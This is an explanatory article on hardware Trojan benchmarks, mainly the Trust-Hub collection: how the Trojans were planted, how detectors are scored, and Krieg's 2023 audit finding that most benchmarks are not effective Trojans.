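# Hardware Trojan Benchmarks: Testing Detectors on Deliberately Inserted Chip Design Flaws

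## What a hardware Trojan is and why detectors are tested on planted ones

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip or its design, made by someone with access to the design who adds, removes or alters a small piece of circuitry. According to Shakya, He and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, a Trojan may change what the circuit does (for instance, by bypassing its encryption), slow the chip down or wear it out early, or leak secrets such as cryptographic keys. Circuitry in a finished chip can't be patched the way software can.

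Researchers have built many detectors, which are programs and laboratory methods that search a design or a chip for Trojans. They test these detectors on circuits in which other researchers have deliberately planted Trojans, most often circuits from a public collection called Trust-Hub.

### From specification to silicon

A chip starts as a specification of what it must do. Engineers turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, written in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. This code describes the registers that hold data and the logic between them. A synthesis program translates the RTL code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires, or nets, that join them. Placement and routing software then gives every gate a position and every wire a path, producing the layout, a geometric plan of the chip usually stored in the GDSII file format. A factory, or foundry, makes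 masks from the layout and uses them to print the circuit onto silicon.

Most companies that design chips no longer own a factory, so they send the layout file to an outside foundry. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) treats this arrangement as the main reason Trojans are a practical worry. *ATTRITION* (Gohil, Guo and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2022 US Department of Defense plan that put the overseas share of microelectronic fabrication at 88%.

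A Trojan can enter at any of these stages. It may be a few extra lines of RTL code, a handful of extra gates in a netlist, or a wire of the wrong width in a layout.

For example, an attacker could add a comparator to a circuit that sends data over a serial line. The comparator is a group of gates that outputs 1 when sixteen particular wires carry the pattern 1010 0110 1100 0011 and 0 otherwise. The attacker then feeds the comparator's signal and the circuit's output bit into an exclusive-or gate. The output bit passes through unchanged when the comparator outputs 0 and flips when it outputs 1.

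The comparator is the **trigger**, the part that activates the Trojan when a rare condition occurs. The exclusive-or gate is the **payload**, the part that does the harm. The serial transmitter, a legitimate design, is the **host circuit**. A copy of the transmitter without the comparator and the extra gate is a **golden model**, a version known to be free of Trojans. An engineer can feed the same inputs to both versions and detect the Trojan from a difference in their outputs, provided that at least one input contains the pattern.

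If the sixteen wires carried random bits, the pattern would appear on average once in 65,536 tries, and a test with 10,000 random inputs would fire the trigger about one time in seven. An attacker can make the trigger much harder to activate by connecting the comparator to rare nets, which are wires that almost always carry the same value. The Trust-Hub circuit EthernetMAC10GE-T710 also has a comparator that looks for one 16-bit pattern, but Shakya and colleagues give its probability of activation as roughly 6.4 × 10⁻²³. At a billion random test patterns per second, a tester would need about half a million years, on average, to activate it.

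Some Trojans have no trigger at all. If someone narrows a power line in the layout, the damage begins as soon as the chip is switched on.

### Who could insert a Trojan, and what a defender can inspect

Three parties can tamper with a chip design: the outside supplier of ready-made design blocks, the design house that combines those blocks into a chip, and the foundry. Shakya and colleagues build their attack models by marking each party as trusted or untrusted, which gives seven combinations with at least one untrusted party. A company that buys off-the-shelf chips faces the worst case because it cannot trust any of the three.

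A design house that buys a block from an outside supplier as RTL code can read the code, look for statements that almost never run, simulate the block, and try to prove mathematically that it matches its documentation. But it has no golden model to compare the block with, because the supplier wrote the only version. According to Shakya and colleagues, most purchased blocks arrive as finished layout or in encrypted form. In those cases the buyer can only apply inputs and look at outputs.

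At the design house, the attacker may be a rogue employee, or an earlier attack may have targeted the design software. Honest colleagues have more information than any other defender because they can see the specification, each stage of the design and the history of every change. They can check the netlist against the RTL code it came from. But a competent insider knows this, and Krieg's *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* assumes an attacker who plans around version control, automated builds and code review. If the whole company is suspect, its customer has little more than the delivered chips to examine.

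When the foundry may have inserted a Trojan, the design house trusts its layout but not the chips made from it. It can apply test inputs to the chips, or measure their power consumption and timing and compare the readings with those of a golden chip, if it has one. It can also take chips apart. In the inspections that Dorschel and colleagues study, analysts grind or etch a chip down, photograph it with an electron microscope and match the images against the layout. This destroys the chip, so the analysts can only check a sample.

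Comparing images of a chip with a trusted layout can still miss a Trojan. Dorschel and colleagues studied published images of four chips, made in processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In every process they found pairs of standard cells (the stock building blocks from which designers assemble a chip) that compute different functions but look the same, or nearly the same, in the images. In most pairs, one cell computes the inverse of the other. They used such pairs to design a backdoor in an open-source processor core that gives an attacker extra privileges and that this kind of inspection would miss. Their result applies to these images, and sharper or more sensitive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs. But they allowed their attacker only to swap one standard cell for another, and a fully malicious foundry could do much more, including changing the chemistry of individual transistors.

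A detector's usefulness depends on who the attacker is. A method that needs a golden model cannot vet a purchased block, and a method that reads RTL code cannot detect changes a foundry makes to the layout years later.

### Why researchers plant Trojans

Someone who builds a detector for network intrusions can test it on recordings of real attacks. Krieg wrote in 2023 that hardware researchers have no such recordings because "no real incidents have been reported so far", so everything in the field rests on assumptions about what an attacker would do. He saw two risks in this. Researchers who publish imagined attacks may be teaching real attackers, and if the imagined attacks are unrealistic, a defence that stops them may not stop any others.

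Researchers also cannot derive Trojans from physics. Manufacturing defects arise from physical processes, so test engineers can model them and work out how many a given test will catch. A Trojan depends on an attacker's intent, and as Shakya and colleagues put it, "Defects can be modeled but intention cannot." Their solution was a shared set of examples. Before it existed, research groups mostly wrote their own Trojans, often ones that suited the detector being tested, and reported results in whatever measure they chose, so nobody could tell whether one method beat another.

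Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) argue in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* that the public examples of planted Trojans are hand-made and far smaller than industrial chips, which can have millions of nets, and that releasing malicious RTL code carries ethical and operational risks. They instead generate harmless structures that statistically resemble Trojans but don't change the circuit's function.

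### Whether anyone has found a real one

Not everyone agrees that there have been no real cases. Gohil and colleagues write that researchers have "discovered and demonstrated" Trojans in silicon, and give three examples. Researchers made two of these Trojans themselves, and the third example is a finding from 2012.

In that year Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs announced that they had found a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a chip that the American company Microsemi sold for military and other uses. The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic the customer configures after buying it. They had extracted a secret key from the chip. With that key, they said, an attacker with physical access to the chip could read out the customer's design, reprogram the chip or ruin it. Because a US company had designed the chip and,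 by their account, a factory in China had made it, the story quickly spread as one of Chinese sabotage.

Microsemi at first said that it had "not been able to confirm or deny" the claim, according to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*. In a fuller reply, which appears in Schneier (2012), *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, the company said that the key opens an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. It said that it disables this facility in every chip it ships and that nobody can access it without the customer's own passcode. SecurityWeek asked what sort of device the researchers had been working on.

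Skorobogatov and Woods answered that the same key worked across four of the company's product families and that they had extracted it in one day. They also said the customer's passcode protected the facility only if the customer set a special fuse, which Microsemi had not told customers about. Another researcher, whom Schneier quotes, thought it was a debugging feature, perhaps one that came with a purchased test block, and that the Chinese manufacturer was very unlikely to have added it.

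The two sides later came closer to agreeing. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, denies ever claiming that China planted anything, and reports that Microsemi confirmed that the feature is its factory test interface. He still calls it a backdoor and maintains that only a new chip design can remove it. The feature is a serious weakness, but not a hardware Trojan in the sense used here, since nobody has shown that anyone put it there to do harm.

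In 2024, the year after Krieg wrote, Teuwen's *MIFARE Classic* described a similar case, a hardware backdoor in the FM11RF08S, a contactless card chip made by Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. Anyone who knows the backdoor's key and has a few minutes with a card can recover all the keys the owner has set. Teuwen also found an older backdoor key that worked on cards from several manufacturers. A hidden command with its own key is almost certainly deliberate, but it could as easily be the maker's service access as sabotage, and we cannot tell which from the key alone.

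No publicly confirmed malicious Trojan appears to have surfaced since. Takshashila's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024) notes a "striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances" and attributes it partly to how hard a well-made backdoor is to find. That explanation may be right, but it is equally consistent with there being many Trojans or none. The two documented backdoors also bear little resemblance to the serial-line example above. Both are access routes behind a secret key, quite possibly built by the makers themselves, whereas the typical planted Trojan is a comparator that an intruder has hidden on rare nets.

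### How to count a detector's hits and misses

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 circuits, 20 of which contain a planted Trojan. It gives each circuit a suspicion score, and the user picks a threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Below are invented counts for three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Trojans found (of 20) | False alarms (of 980 clean circuits) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
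|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.2% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Middle | 15 | 10 | 0.75 | 1.0% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Loose | 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 8.2% | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The **true-positive rate**, also called recall, is the share of Trojans the detector finds, which is 15 of 20 at the middle threshold. The 5 it misses give an evasion rate of 25%. The **false-positive rate** is the share of clean circuits that set off an alarm, here 10 of 980. **Precision** is the share of alarms that are correct, here 15 of 25. Accuracy is nearly useless when Trojans are this scarce, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 98% of the circuits.

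**F1** combines precision and the true-positive rate in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × true-positive rate / (precision + true-positive rate)

F1 stays low if either precision or the true-positive rate is low. The loose threshold finds every Trojan, but its 80 false alarms lower F1 to 0.33. F1 also depends on the chosen threshold, and **average precision** (AP) removes that dependence. To calculate it, one lowers the threshold step by step, multiplies the precision at each step by the gain in true-positive rate since the step before, and adds up the products. With only the three thresholds in the table, this gives 0.50 × 0.83 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20, or about 0.62. In practice, the calculation uses every score the detector gave.

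Precision, F1 and AP change with the proportion of Trojans in the test set, even when the detector stays the same. If 500 of the 1,000 circuits had contained a Trojan, and the two rates at the middle threshold had stayed the same, precision would have been about 0.99 instead of 0.60.

Some studies count units other than whole circuits. Methods that generate test inputs usually report an activation rate, the share of planted Trojans whose triggers those inputs activate. Many netlist detectors classify each gate or net separately, which makes the imbalance much greater than in the table. The Ethernet circuit behind EthernetMAC10GE-T710 has 102,047 components. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about a thousand of them, while the Trojan may consist of a few dozen gates.

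## How the Trust-Hub circuits were built

Hassan Salmani and Mark Tehranipoor developed the Trojan circuits on Trust-Hub with several colleagues, funded by a series of grants from the US National Science Foundation. The grant database Grantome lists one of $447,693 to the University of Connecticut, which ran from March 2011 to February 2015 and covered the circuits, three hardware platforms for checking them, and a website for sharing papers, source code and tools. Grantome also lists a companion award, CNS 0958533. A later grant supported the 2017 paper by Shakya and colleagues, which gives the fullest account of how the team built the circuits.

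The Trust-Hub collection was meant to replace the Trojans that research groups made for themselves. Those groups also differed in how large a circuit they used, how hard their triggers were to fire, and how much process variation (the small differences between chips from one factory) they allowed for. Shakya and colleagues had the more basic worry that the home-made Trojans might not get past the tests factories already run on finished chips. A Trojan that those tests catch is no challenge for a specialised detector.

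Since the 1980s, chip researchers had already been comparing their testing and synthesis programs on shared public sets of circuits such as ISCAS '85 and ISCAS '89. The Trust-Hub team took several host circuits from ISCAS '89 and others from open-source hardware projects. They call a host with a documented Trojan planted in it a **trust benchmark**.

### What the collection contains

Krieg counted 106 trust benchmarks in 2023. The table groups them by host circuit and by the form in which the design comes.

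| Host circuit | What it is | RTL | Netlist | Layout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | encryption | 27 | 1 | 0 | 28 |
| RS232 | serial port | 14 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| EthernetMAC10GE | network controller | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| s15850, s35932, s38417, s38584 | ISCAS '89 test circuits | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| b15, b19 | ITC '99 test circuits | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| MC8051 | microcontroller | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
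| BasicRSA | encryption | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| PIC16F84 | microcontroller | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| wb_conmax | bus interconnect | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| MultPyramid | undocumented function | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| TRIT | automatically generated | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| memctrl | memory controller | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| vga | graphics controller | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **All** | | **59** | **39** | **8** | **106** |

Exactly half of the benchmarks are built on two host circuits, AES and RS232. Benchmarks with the same host share most of their circuitry, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

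Shakya and colleagues sorted an earlier version of the Trust-Hub collection by what the Trojans do. They listed 35 that change the circuit's function, 34 that deny service, 24 that leak information and 3 that degrade performance. Most have a trigger, and 11 are always on. Many categories in their classification are empty. For example, no Trojan is inserted during specification, testing or packaging, and none is located in a memory.

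In *A Computer Scientist's Evaluation of Publically Available Hardware Trojan Benchmarks*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Slayback (2015) described many of these Trojans in plain terms. AES-T400 activates when the circuit receives a block of all ones to encrypt. It then copies the secret key into a register and shifts it one bit at a time for transmission. AES-T500 activates after a particular series of inputs and rotates a register of alternating ones and zeros on every clock cycle, which wastes power.

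The BasicRSA Trojans are simpler. RSA encrypts a number by raising it to an exponent, which may be secret. When the input to BasicRSA-T100 is the hexadecimal value 44444444, the circuit outputs the exponent instead of the result. BasicRSA-T200 replaces the exponent with 1, so the message comes out unencrypted.

The triggers of AES-T400 and these two RSA Trojans compare the circuit's input with a fixed value, so they don't need rare nets inside the design. How rarely they fire depends on the width of the input. A random 128-bit block is all ones about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries, and a random 32-bit number matches 44444444 about once in 4.3 billion.

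### Why the published counts disagree

Sources give different totals for the Trust-Hub benchmarks. According to the project report in Grantome, there were more than 100 by 2015. Shakya and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had developed about a hundred and that 91 were on the website, but their table of benchmarks by design level accounts for only 88. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) gives 96 benchmarks on 16 designs.

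Most of the difference between 91 and 106 seems to come from added benchmarks. The 2017 table names 14 hosts. Krieg's inventory has the same 14, plus b15 with four benchmarks, memctrl with one, and TRIT with two. Adding b15 and memctrl to the 91 gives 96 benchmarks on 16 hosts, which matches the 2022 figure. This is inferred from the totals, since nobody seems to have published a history of the additions. The two TRIT entries bring the total to 98, and the remaining eight would then be new or reclassified files in older families.

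The effects in the 2017 table also add up to 96, but for a different reason, because a benchmark with two effects is counted twice. The breakdown by level has also changed. Shakya and colleagues listed 12 layout benchmarks, some of them on RS232, while Krieg found 8, none of them on RS232.

### Names and documentation

A benchmark's name has the form DesignName-Tn#$, where DesignName is the host circuit, n is the Trojan's one- or two-digit number, # is a digit for its placement, and $ is a digit for its version. For example, MC8051-T1000 is Trojan 10 in the 8051 microcontroller, at placement 0, version 0, and EthernetMAC10GE-T710 is Trojan 7 in the Ethernet controller, at placement 1, version 0. The numbering is separate for each host, so Trojan 1 in one circuit may have nothing in common with Trojan 1 in another.

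Most benchmarks come as an archive with a description and the design files. The folder for AES-T800, which Krieg examined, has a PDF, a plain-text version of it, and separate directories for the clean and infected designs. The documentation gives the Trojan's effect, its size, the probability that its trigger fires (for netlists and layouts) and the inputs that fire it. It also gives the Trojan's exact location, often with a snippet of its code or gates. Most benchmarks include two test programs, one that runs the clean design and one that triggers the Trojan.

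Shakya and colleagues published the Trojans' locations with the circuits so that researchers could calculate a detector's accuracy. They asked researchers to consult the locations only after running the detector, but nothing enforces this request. A developer who has seen the locations can also unintentionally tune a detector to these particular Trojans.

The files that come with a benchmark also affect how well it represents different kinds of attacker. Shakya and colleagues give the example of EthernetMAC10GE-T200, which has an infected layout and a clean netlist but no clean layout or RTL code. Without RTL code, it cannot represent a malicious supplier of RTL blocks. A design house that suspects its foundry would have a clean layout, so the user must generate one from the netlist before the benchmark can represent a malicious foundry.

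### Finding places to hide a Trojan

The team inserted the Trojans by hand but used software to find places where a Trojan would be hard to notice. The method depended on the design level.

The benchmark designers looked for statements in RTL code that seldom run. Their measure, *statement hardness*, is the number of values a control signal can take divided by the number of those values that let the statement run. A statement that runs at only one of a 16-bit signal's 65,536 values has a hardness of 65,536. A second measure, *observability*, reflects how directly a signal feeds the circuit's outputs, and is 0 for a signal that feeds none directly. In b01, a small ITC '99 circuit, the hardest statement scored 64, and observability reached 0.5. In the larger b05, these figures were about 440,000 and 0, which makes b05 a much better place to hide a Trojan.

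In netlists the search has three parts. Shakya and colleagues demonstrate it on the Ethernet controller, which has 102,669 nets.

The program first estimates how often each net switches between 0 and 1, assuming that every circuit input and every stored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An AND gate with ten such inputs outputs 1 only once in 1,024 patterns, so the net behind it rarely switches. A Trojan connected to such nets is hard to trigger, and its own gates rarely switch, so they use little power. The table shows how many nets fall below each threshold in the Ethernet controller and four smaller hosts.

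| Host | All nets | Below 0.1 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EthernetMAC10GE | 102,669 | 23,783 | 7,003 | 367 | 99 |
| b19 | 70,259 | 14,482 | 8,389 | 5,533 | 4,530 |
| s38417 | 5,669 | 589 | 291 | 219 | 69 |
| s38584 | 7,203 | 817 | 197 | 85 | 30 |
| s35932 | 6,269 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The host circuits differ widely on this measure. About 6% of the nets in b19 fall below the strictest threshold, compared with 0.1% in the Ethernet controller. No net in s35932 falls below even the loosest threshold, so the triggers of the collection's three Trojans in that circuit cannot rely on nets that are rare in this sense.

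The program then filters the nets by timing, keeping those on faster paths. Every wire and gate that a Trojan attaches to a net adds capacitance, which is roughly the amount of charge the net needs to change its value, and so slows the signal. On the chip's slowest paths, its *critical paths*, even a small delay could show up in a speed test. In the Ethernet controller, 14,927 paths had less than 70% of the capacitance of the path with the most, and the researchers assume that testers can only measure paths above that level. The program also avoids taking several nets from one path, because their delays would add up.

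The last part is a structural analysis. Factories check chips with test patterns that set a net to a value and look for the effect at an output or in a readable register. These tests miss some nets, for instance because redundant logic masks their effect, and those nets are ideal places to connect a Trojan.

The final list contains rarely switching nets that either escape the structural tests or lie on separate, faster paths. For the Ethernet controller, the program returned 494 nets, about half a percent of the total. Only 367 nets had a switching probability below 0.001, so the cut-off must have been higher than that, though Shakya and colleagues don't give it.

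They write that the factory's structural test patterns also can't test the listed nets. That can't be true of the Ethernet controller, because the same analysis did not find "a single untestable fault" in it. Its 494 nets were listed only for their rarity and timing. A Trojan there more likely escapes the factory tests because they check faults one at a time, whereas the trigger needs particular values on many nets at once.

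For layouts, the team also had to find physical room for the Trojan. A foundry can add gates only where the layout has empty space and the metal layers above have free channels for wiring. In a layout of b15 with 3,296 cells, the emptier regions near the edge had room for about 41 of the smallest gates on average. That is enough for a small Trojan, since the comparators in the Ethernet controller have 12 cells. The team then looked for regions with both empty space and rarely switching nets on fast paths. In one such region, more than ten suitable nets ran close to the free space.

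### Attaching the trigger and checking it

To build a trigger, the software applies random inputs to the netlist, lists the nets whose less common value appears with a probability below a threshold such as 0.0001, and picks one of them at random for each trigger input.

Two rare values may never occur together. For example, if one net always carries the opposite of another, a trigger that needs a 1 on both will never fire. The team therefore used TetraMAX, a commercial program that generates test patterns, to find at least one input that fires each candidate trigger. They then connected the trigger to a payload by hand. Having one input that fires the trigger is a weak requirement, and Krieg has since disputed that most of the finished benchmarks work as Trojans.

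The opposite check is for triggers that fire too easily. A set of programs called the Trojan Evaluation Suite generates the patterns that a factory would use to find stuck wires and slow paths, applies them in simulation and records every transition on every net, including those inside the Trojan. If any pattern fires the payload, the Trojan is not useful as a benchmark.

Their worked example uses random inputs instead of factory patterns. They added a comparator that detects one 16-bit pattern to the Ethernet controller and applied 5,218 random inputs. The circuit made 106,664,486 transitions, 4,229 of them inside the Trojan, and the payload never changed the net it controls. This is weak evidence of stealth, because 5,218 inputs would have had only about an 8% chance of producing the pattern even if the sixteen nets had carried fair random bits. The chance is far smaller on rare nets.

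### The detectability score

Shakya and colleagues also wanted a number for how visible a Trojan is to someone who measures a chip's power consumption and timing. Their score, *detectability*, combines two ratios:

x = (A_T / S_T) / (A_F / S_F)

y = C_added / C_path

detectability = √(x² + y²)

A_T is the number of transitions inside the Trojan during a simulation, and S_T is the number of cells in it. A_F and S_F are the same quantities for the clean circuit, so x compares the activity of an average Trojan cell with that of an average host cell. C_added is the capacitance the Trojan adds, and C_path is the original capacitance of the largest path it touches.

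The first example is a Trojan consisting of a 12-cell comparator in the Ethernet controller, which has 102,047 cells. The Trojan made 10,682 transitions, or about 890 per cell, and the clean circuit made 106,664,486, or about 1,045 per cell, so x = 890 / 1,045 ≈ 0.852. The Trojan added 0.00029 picofarads to a path of 0.04136, so y ≈ 0.007. The square root of 0.852² + 0.007² is also about 0.852, because this Trojan barely affects timing.

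A higher score means that the Trojan is easier to detect, as the paper's examples show, although the paper at one point calls the score "the difficulty of detecting a Trojan". The team placed the same comparator at three other locations in the controller and got 0.344, 0.304 and 1.079, so location alone changed the score by a factor of more than three. The comparator that scored 1.079 was the easiest of the four to detect because it was attached to the busiest nets, and its cells switched slightly more often than the host's.

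Scores for the other netlist benchmarks range from 0.014 for s38584-T200, which made no transitions, to 2.846 for s38584-T300, whose 731 gates added nearly three times as much capacitance as the path originally had. These scores don't follow the printed formula, which takes the square root of the sum of the squares of x and y. Recalculating them from the paper's measurements shows that they are the sum of x and y. For s38417-T200, x is 0.237 and y is 0.174, so the formula gives 0.294, but the paper prints 0.411.

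The discrepancy can change a ranking. The printed scores are 1.263 for s35932-T200 and 1.259 for s38584-T100, which makes s35932-T200 marginally easier to detect. With the square root, the scores are about 0.99 and 1.20, so s38584-T100 is clearly easier. Anyone who sorts benchmarks by difficulty should recompute the scores first.

Even when correctly calculated, the score has limits because it is not a probability. The first comparator made only 0.01% of all the transitions in the chip, few enough for noise to easily hide them in a power measurement, yet it scores 0.85 because x is an average per cell. The score also leaves out how rare the trigger is and what the Trojan looks like in the code or netlist. It is therefore a poor guide to how hard a benchmark is for a detector that reads the design, or for one that tries to fire the trigger.

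### What a trigger probability means

The documentation's trigger probability is the chance that one random input fires the Trojan. If that chance is p, the chance that at least one of N independent random inputs fires it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to N × p as long as the product is small.

A random input fires the trigger in EthernetMAC10GE-T710 with probability p = 6.4 × 10⁻²³. A year of testing at a billion random inputs per second would try about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ inputs and have about a 2 in a million chance of firing it.

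A comparator can be this hard to fire even if no single required value is extraordinarily rare. If its sixteen nets are independent and each carries its required value about 4.1% of the time, the probability that it fires is 0.041¹⁶, or about 6.4 × 10⁻²³. The true probability can be much higher if the required values tend to occur together, and it is zero if they cannot all occur at once.

Other benchmarks have triggers that are much easier to fire. The trigger of RS232-T1700, a comparator on the serial port, has a probability of 1.59 × 10⁻⁷, so a tester would need about 6 million random inputs on average to fire it. That would take 6 milliseconds at a billion inputs per second, or under two hours at a thousand per second. RS232-T1200 has a sequential trigger, which needs a series of values over time. Its probability is 8.47 × 10⁻¹¹, so a tester would need about 12 billion inputs on average.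 Firing the trigger of RS232-T1700 counts as one Trojan found, as does firing the much harder trigger of EthernetMAC10GE-T710.

These figures apply to a tester who picks inputs at random. An attacker who knows the pattern and can control the inputs can trigger the Trojan on the first attempt. A tester can also do better than chance by choosing inputs that drive rare nets to their rare values.

### TRIT, a tool for making new Trojans

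All these Trojans are static, with a fixed location, size and trigger. In 2018 Cruz, Huang and colleagues at the University of Florida introduced a tool called TRIT in *An Automated Configurable Trojan Insertion Framework for Dynamic Trust Benchmarks*. They argued that there were too few benchmarks, and that the existing ones were biased because researchers knew in advance where the Trojan was and what triggered it. TRIT lets researchers insert new Trojans into any suitable netlist without needing to know where they were placed.

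The user chooses how many nets feed the trigger, how many of them must be rare, and the threshold below which a net counts as rare. Other settings control the number of Trojans, the kind of trigger, and whether the payload disrupts the circuit or leaks information. The user can also supply their own Trojan as a template, and the tool finds suitable connections for it.

TRIT calculates the probability of each value on every net and picks trigger nets at random from those that rarely take one of their values. If the user asks for a mixture, it also picks from the other nets. It discards combinations of trigger values that no input can produce. It then picks a random payload net that comes after all the trigger nets in the signal flow, so that the Trojan can't feed back into its own trigger. TRIT also discards a payload net if a change there could never reach an output. The basic version works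 like the serial-line Trojan described earlier, with an AND gate as the trigger and an exclusive-or gate as the payload.

Because the choice is random, the number of possible Trojans is huge. The Ethernet controller has 99 nets in its rarest group, and there are about 1.1 billion ways to choose six of them. Some of those combinations could never occur, but a researcher could still draw a fresh set of Trojans for each test, or thousands for training a machine-learning detector.

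Cruz and colleagues inserted Trojans with six or seven trigger nets, all or all but one of them rare, into ISCAS '89 circuits. They reported that COTD, a state-of-the-art detector, had "poor efficacy" on the new circuits. COTD scores each net on how hard it is to set to a chosen value and how hard its value is to observe from outside, sorts the nets into three clusters by these scores, and treats extreme ones as suspicious. It still found every Trojan signal, but it now raised false alarms in every circuit. This lowered its precision, so its F1 would have fallen while its true-positive rate stayed at 1.

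They traced the false alarms to the payload gate. A gate connected to a trigger that almost never fires is hard to control, and its extreme scores spread to the legitimate gates around it. They also noted that circuits without *scan chains*, the extra wiring that lets test engineers set and read registers directly, produce extreme scores on ordinary nets. Some of the false alarms may therefore come from the host circuits rather than the new Trojans. Running COTD on the same hosts without a Trojan would show how many.

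Random insertion also makes Trojans less realistic. Krieg left the TRIT entries out of his study because their hosts have no documented function and their payloads alter random signals, whereas he assumes an attacker who wants something specific, such as an encryption key. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* criticises earlier automatic tools for choosing nets only by signal probability, which makes the Trojans hard to trigger in testing but limits their variety. Other researchers have since selected Trojans for their ability to evade a detector. TRIT also works only on netlists. *DTjRTL*, by Dai, Liu and colleagues, presents a configurable tool that inserts Trojans into RTL code, the form in which suppliers often deliver design blocks and in which more than half of Trust-Hub's benchmarks are provided.

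## Whether the planted Trojans work as Trojans

In 2023 Christian Krieg of TU Wien reported that only three of the 83 Trust-Hub benchmarks he examined were Trojans that an attacker could use. The others had undocumented limitations. Some triggers never fired, some always fired, and some Trojans disappeared when he turned the RTL code into gates. By then, researchers had been testing detectors on these circuits for more than a decade. Krieg presented the audit at ICCAD, a peer-reviewed conference on chip-design software.

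### What Krieg required of a benchmark

Krieg treats each benchmark as a design block that a customer builds into a larger chip. The infected block must follow the same specification as the Trojan-free one and connect without changes to the surrounding design, because a difference from the data sheet might reveal the attack. The attacker may be a malicious supplier, an insider at a design house, or an outsider who has broken into the development process. Krieg assumes the attacker is a skilled engineer who can trigger the Trojan at will.

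From this threat model he derives four properties, each of which a benchmark either has or lacks:

- **Correctness (C):** the host circuit and the Trojan both do what their specifications say, and the code follows good practice, so design tools raise no warnings.
- **Maliciousness (M):** the Trojan compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its data, and the attacker can actually reach the trigger.
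- **Stealthiness (S):** the Trojan stays hidden during design and testing. It is very unlikely to fire by accident, imitates the coding style of its host, and adds no files, modules or ports that a customer would notice.
- **Persistence (P):** the Trojan survives synthesis and routine optimisation, so it would exist in the hardware.

A benchmark is effective (E) only if it has all four:

E = C ∧ M ∧ S ∧ P

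Krieg and twelve students compared each benchmark's clean and infected versions, starting with the documentation and file lists. They then looked at the top-level structure, simulated the design, and read the source code.

### AES-T800 step by step

Krieg's worked example is AES-T800. According to its documentation, this Trojan leaks the encryption key through a covert channel after four specific 128-bit plaintext blocks arrive in order.

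The clean folder contains six files and the infected folder contains ten. Five of the ten are new, including one named Trojan_Trigger.v, and a simulation script from the clean folder is missing. The infected design also wraps the original AES circuit in a new top-level module, which adds a reset input and an output called Capacitance. A customer who followed the original data sheet would have no reason to connect either.

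Krieg then simulated the RTL code with the test program that comes with the benchmark. The trigger signal went from 0 to 1 after the fourth block, as documented. He synthesised the design with Yosys, an open-source synthesis program, and ran the same test on the result. This time the trigger went to 1 as soon as the reset signal dropped, instead of after the fourth block.

The trigger records its progress in four one-bit variables. Its code sets a variable to 1 when the right block arrives and to 0 during reset, and doesn't assign it at any other time, so the variable has to keep its value. Designers usually store such a bit in a flip-flop, which changes only when the clock ticks. But this code never refers to the clock, so the Verilog synthesis standard calls for a latch, which copies its input while its enable signal is on and then holds the last value.

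Krieg attributes the fault to the unpredictable timing of latches and doesn't trace it further, but the code suggests a cause. Each latch is open during reset and copies a value that is 0 during reset and 1 otherwise. When reset ends, the latch closes at the same moment as its input changes to 1. If the input changes first, the latch stores the 1, and if all four latches do this, the trigger fires. Which change comes first depends on the program's internal ordering in a simulation and on wire delays in a chip, so a manufactured copy might behave differently.

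The payload of AES-T800 mixes the lowest byte of the key with a pseudo-random sequence, so that the leaked bits look like noise. After synthesis, it starts leaking straight after reset, so ordinary testing might detect it. The bits leave the circuit through the Capacitance output. If the customer leaves that output unconnected, the optimiser may remove the payload, and with it the whole Trojan. Krieg marked AES-T800 as malicious but failed it on the other three properties. He didn't build the measuring equipment needed to check whether an attacker could recover the key.

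Slayback had already found the latches in AES-T500 and AES-T700 in 2015 using Vivado, a commercial program, so they are not specific to Yosys. He also had to add outputs to the Trojan modules of AES-T500 and AES-T600 before he could see what was inside them in Vivado.

### The results by host circuit

The three benchmarks that passed were BasicRSA-T100, memctrl-T100 and wb_conmax-T300. The Trojan in BasicRSA-T100 outputs the secret exponent and consists of only a comparator and a switch in Slayback's schematic. Krieg singled out memctrl-T100 as a model for future benchmarks because its attack combines hardware with software.

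The table below counts the benchmarks that Krieg marked as having each property. It covers 82 benchmarks. Krieg writes of 83, but his results table has 82 rows, and subtracting the benchmarks he set aside from the full 106 also leaves 82.

| Host circuit | Examined | Correct | Malicious | Stealthy | Persistent | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 28 | 3 | 22 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| RS232, RTL | 14 | 0 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
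| RS232, netlist | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| s35932, s38417, s38584 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| MC8051 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| PIC16F84 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BasicRSA | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| wb_conmax | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| vga_lcd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
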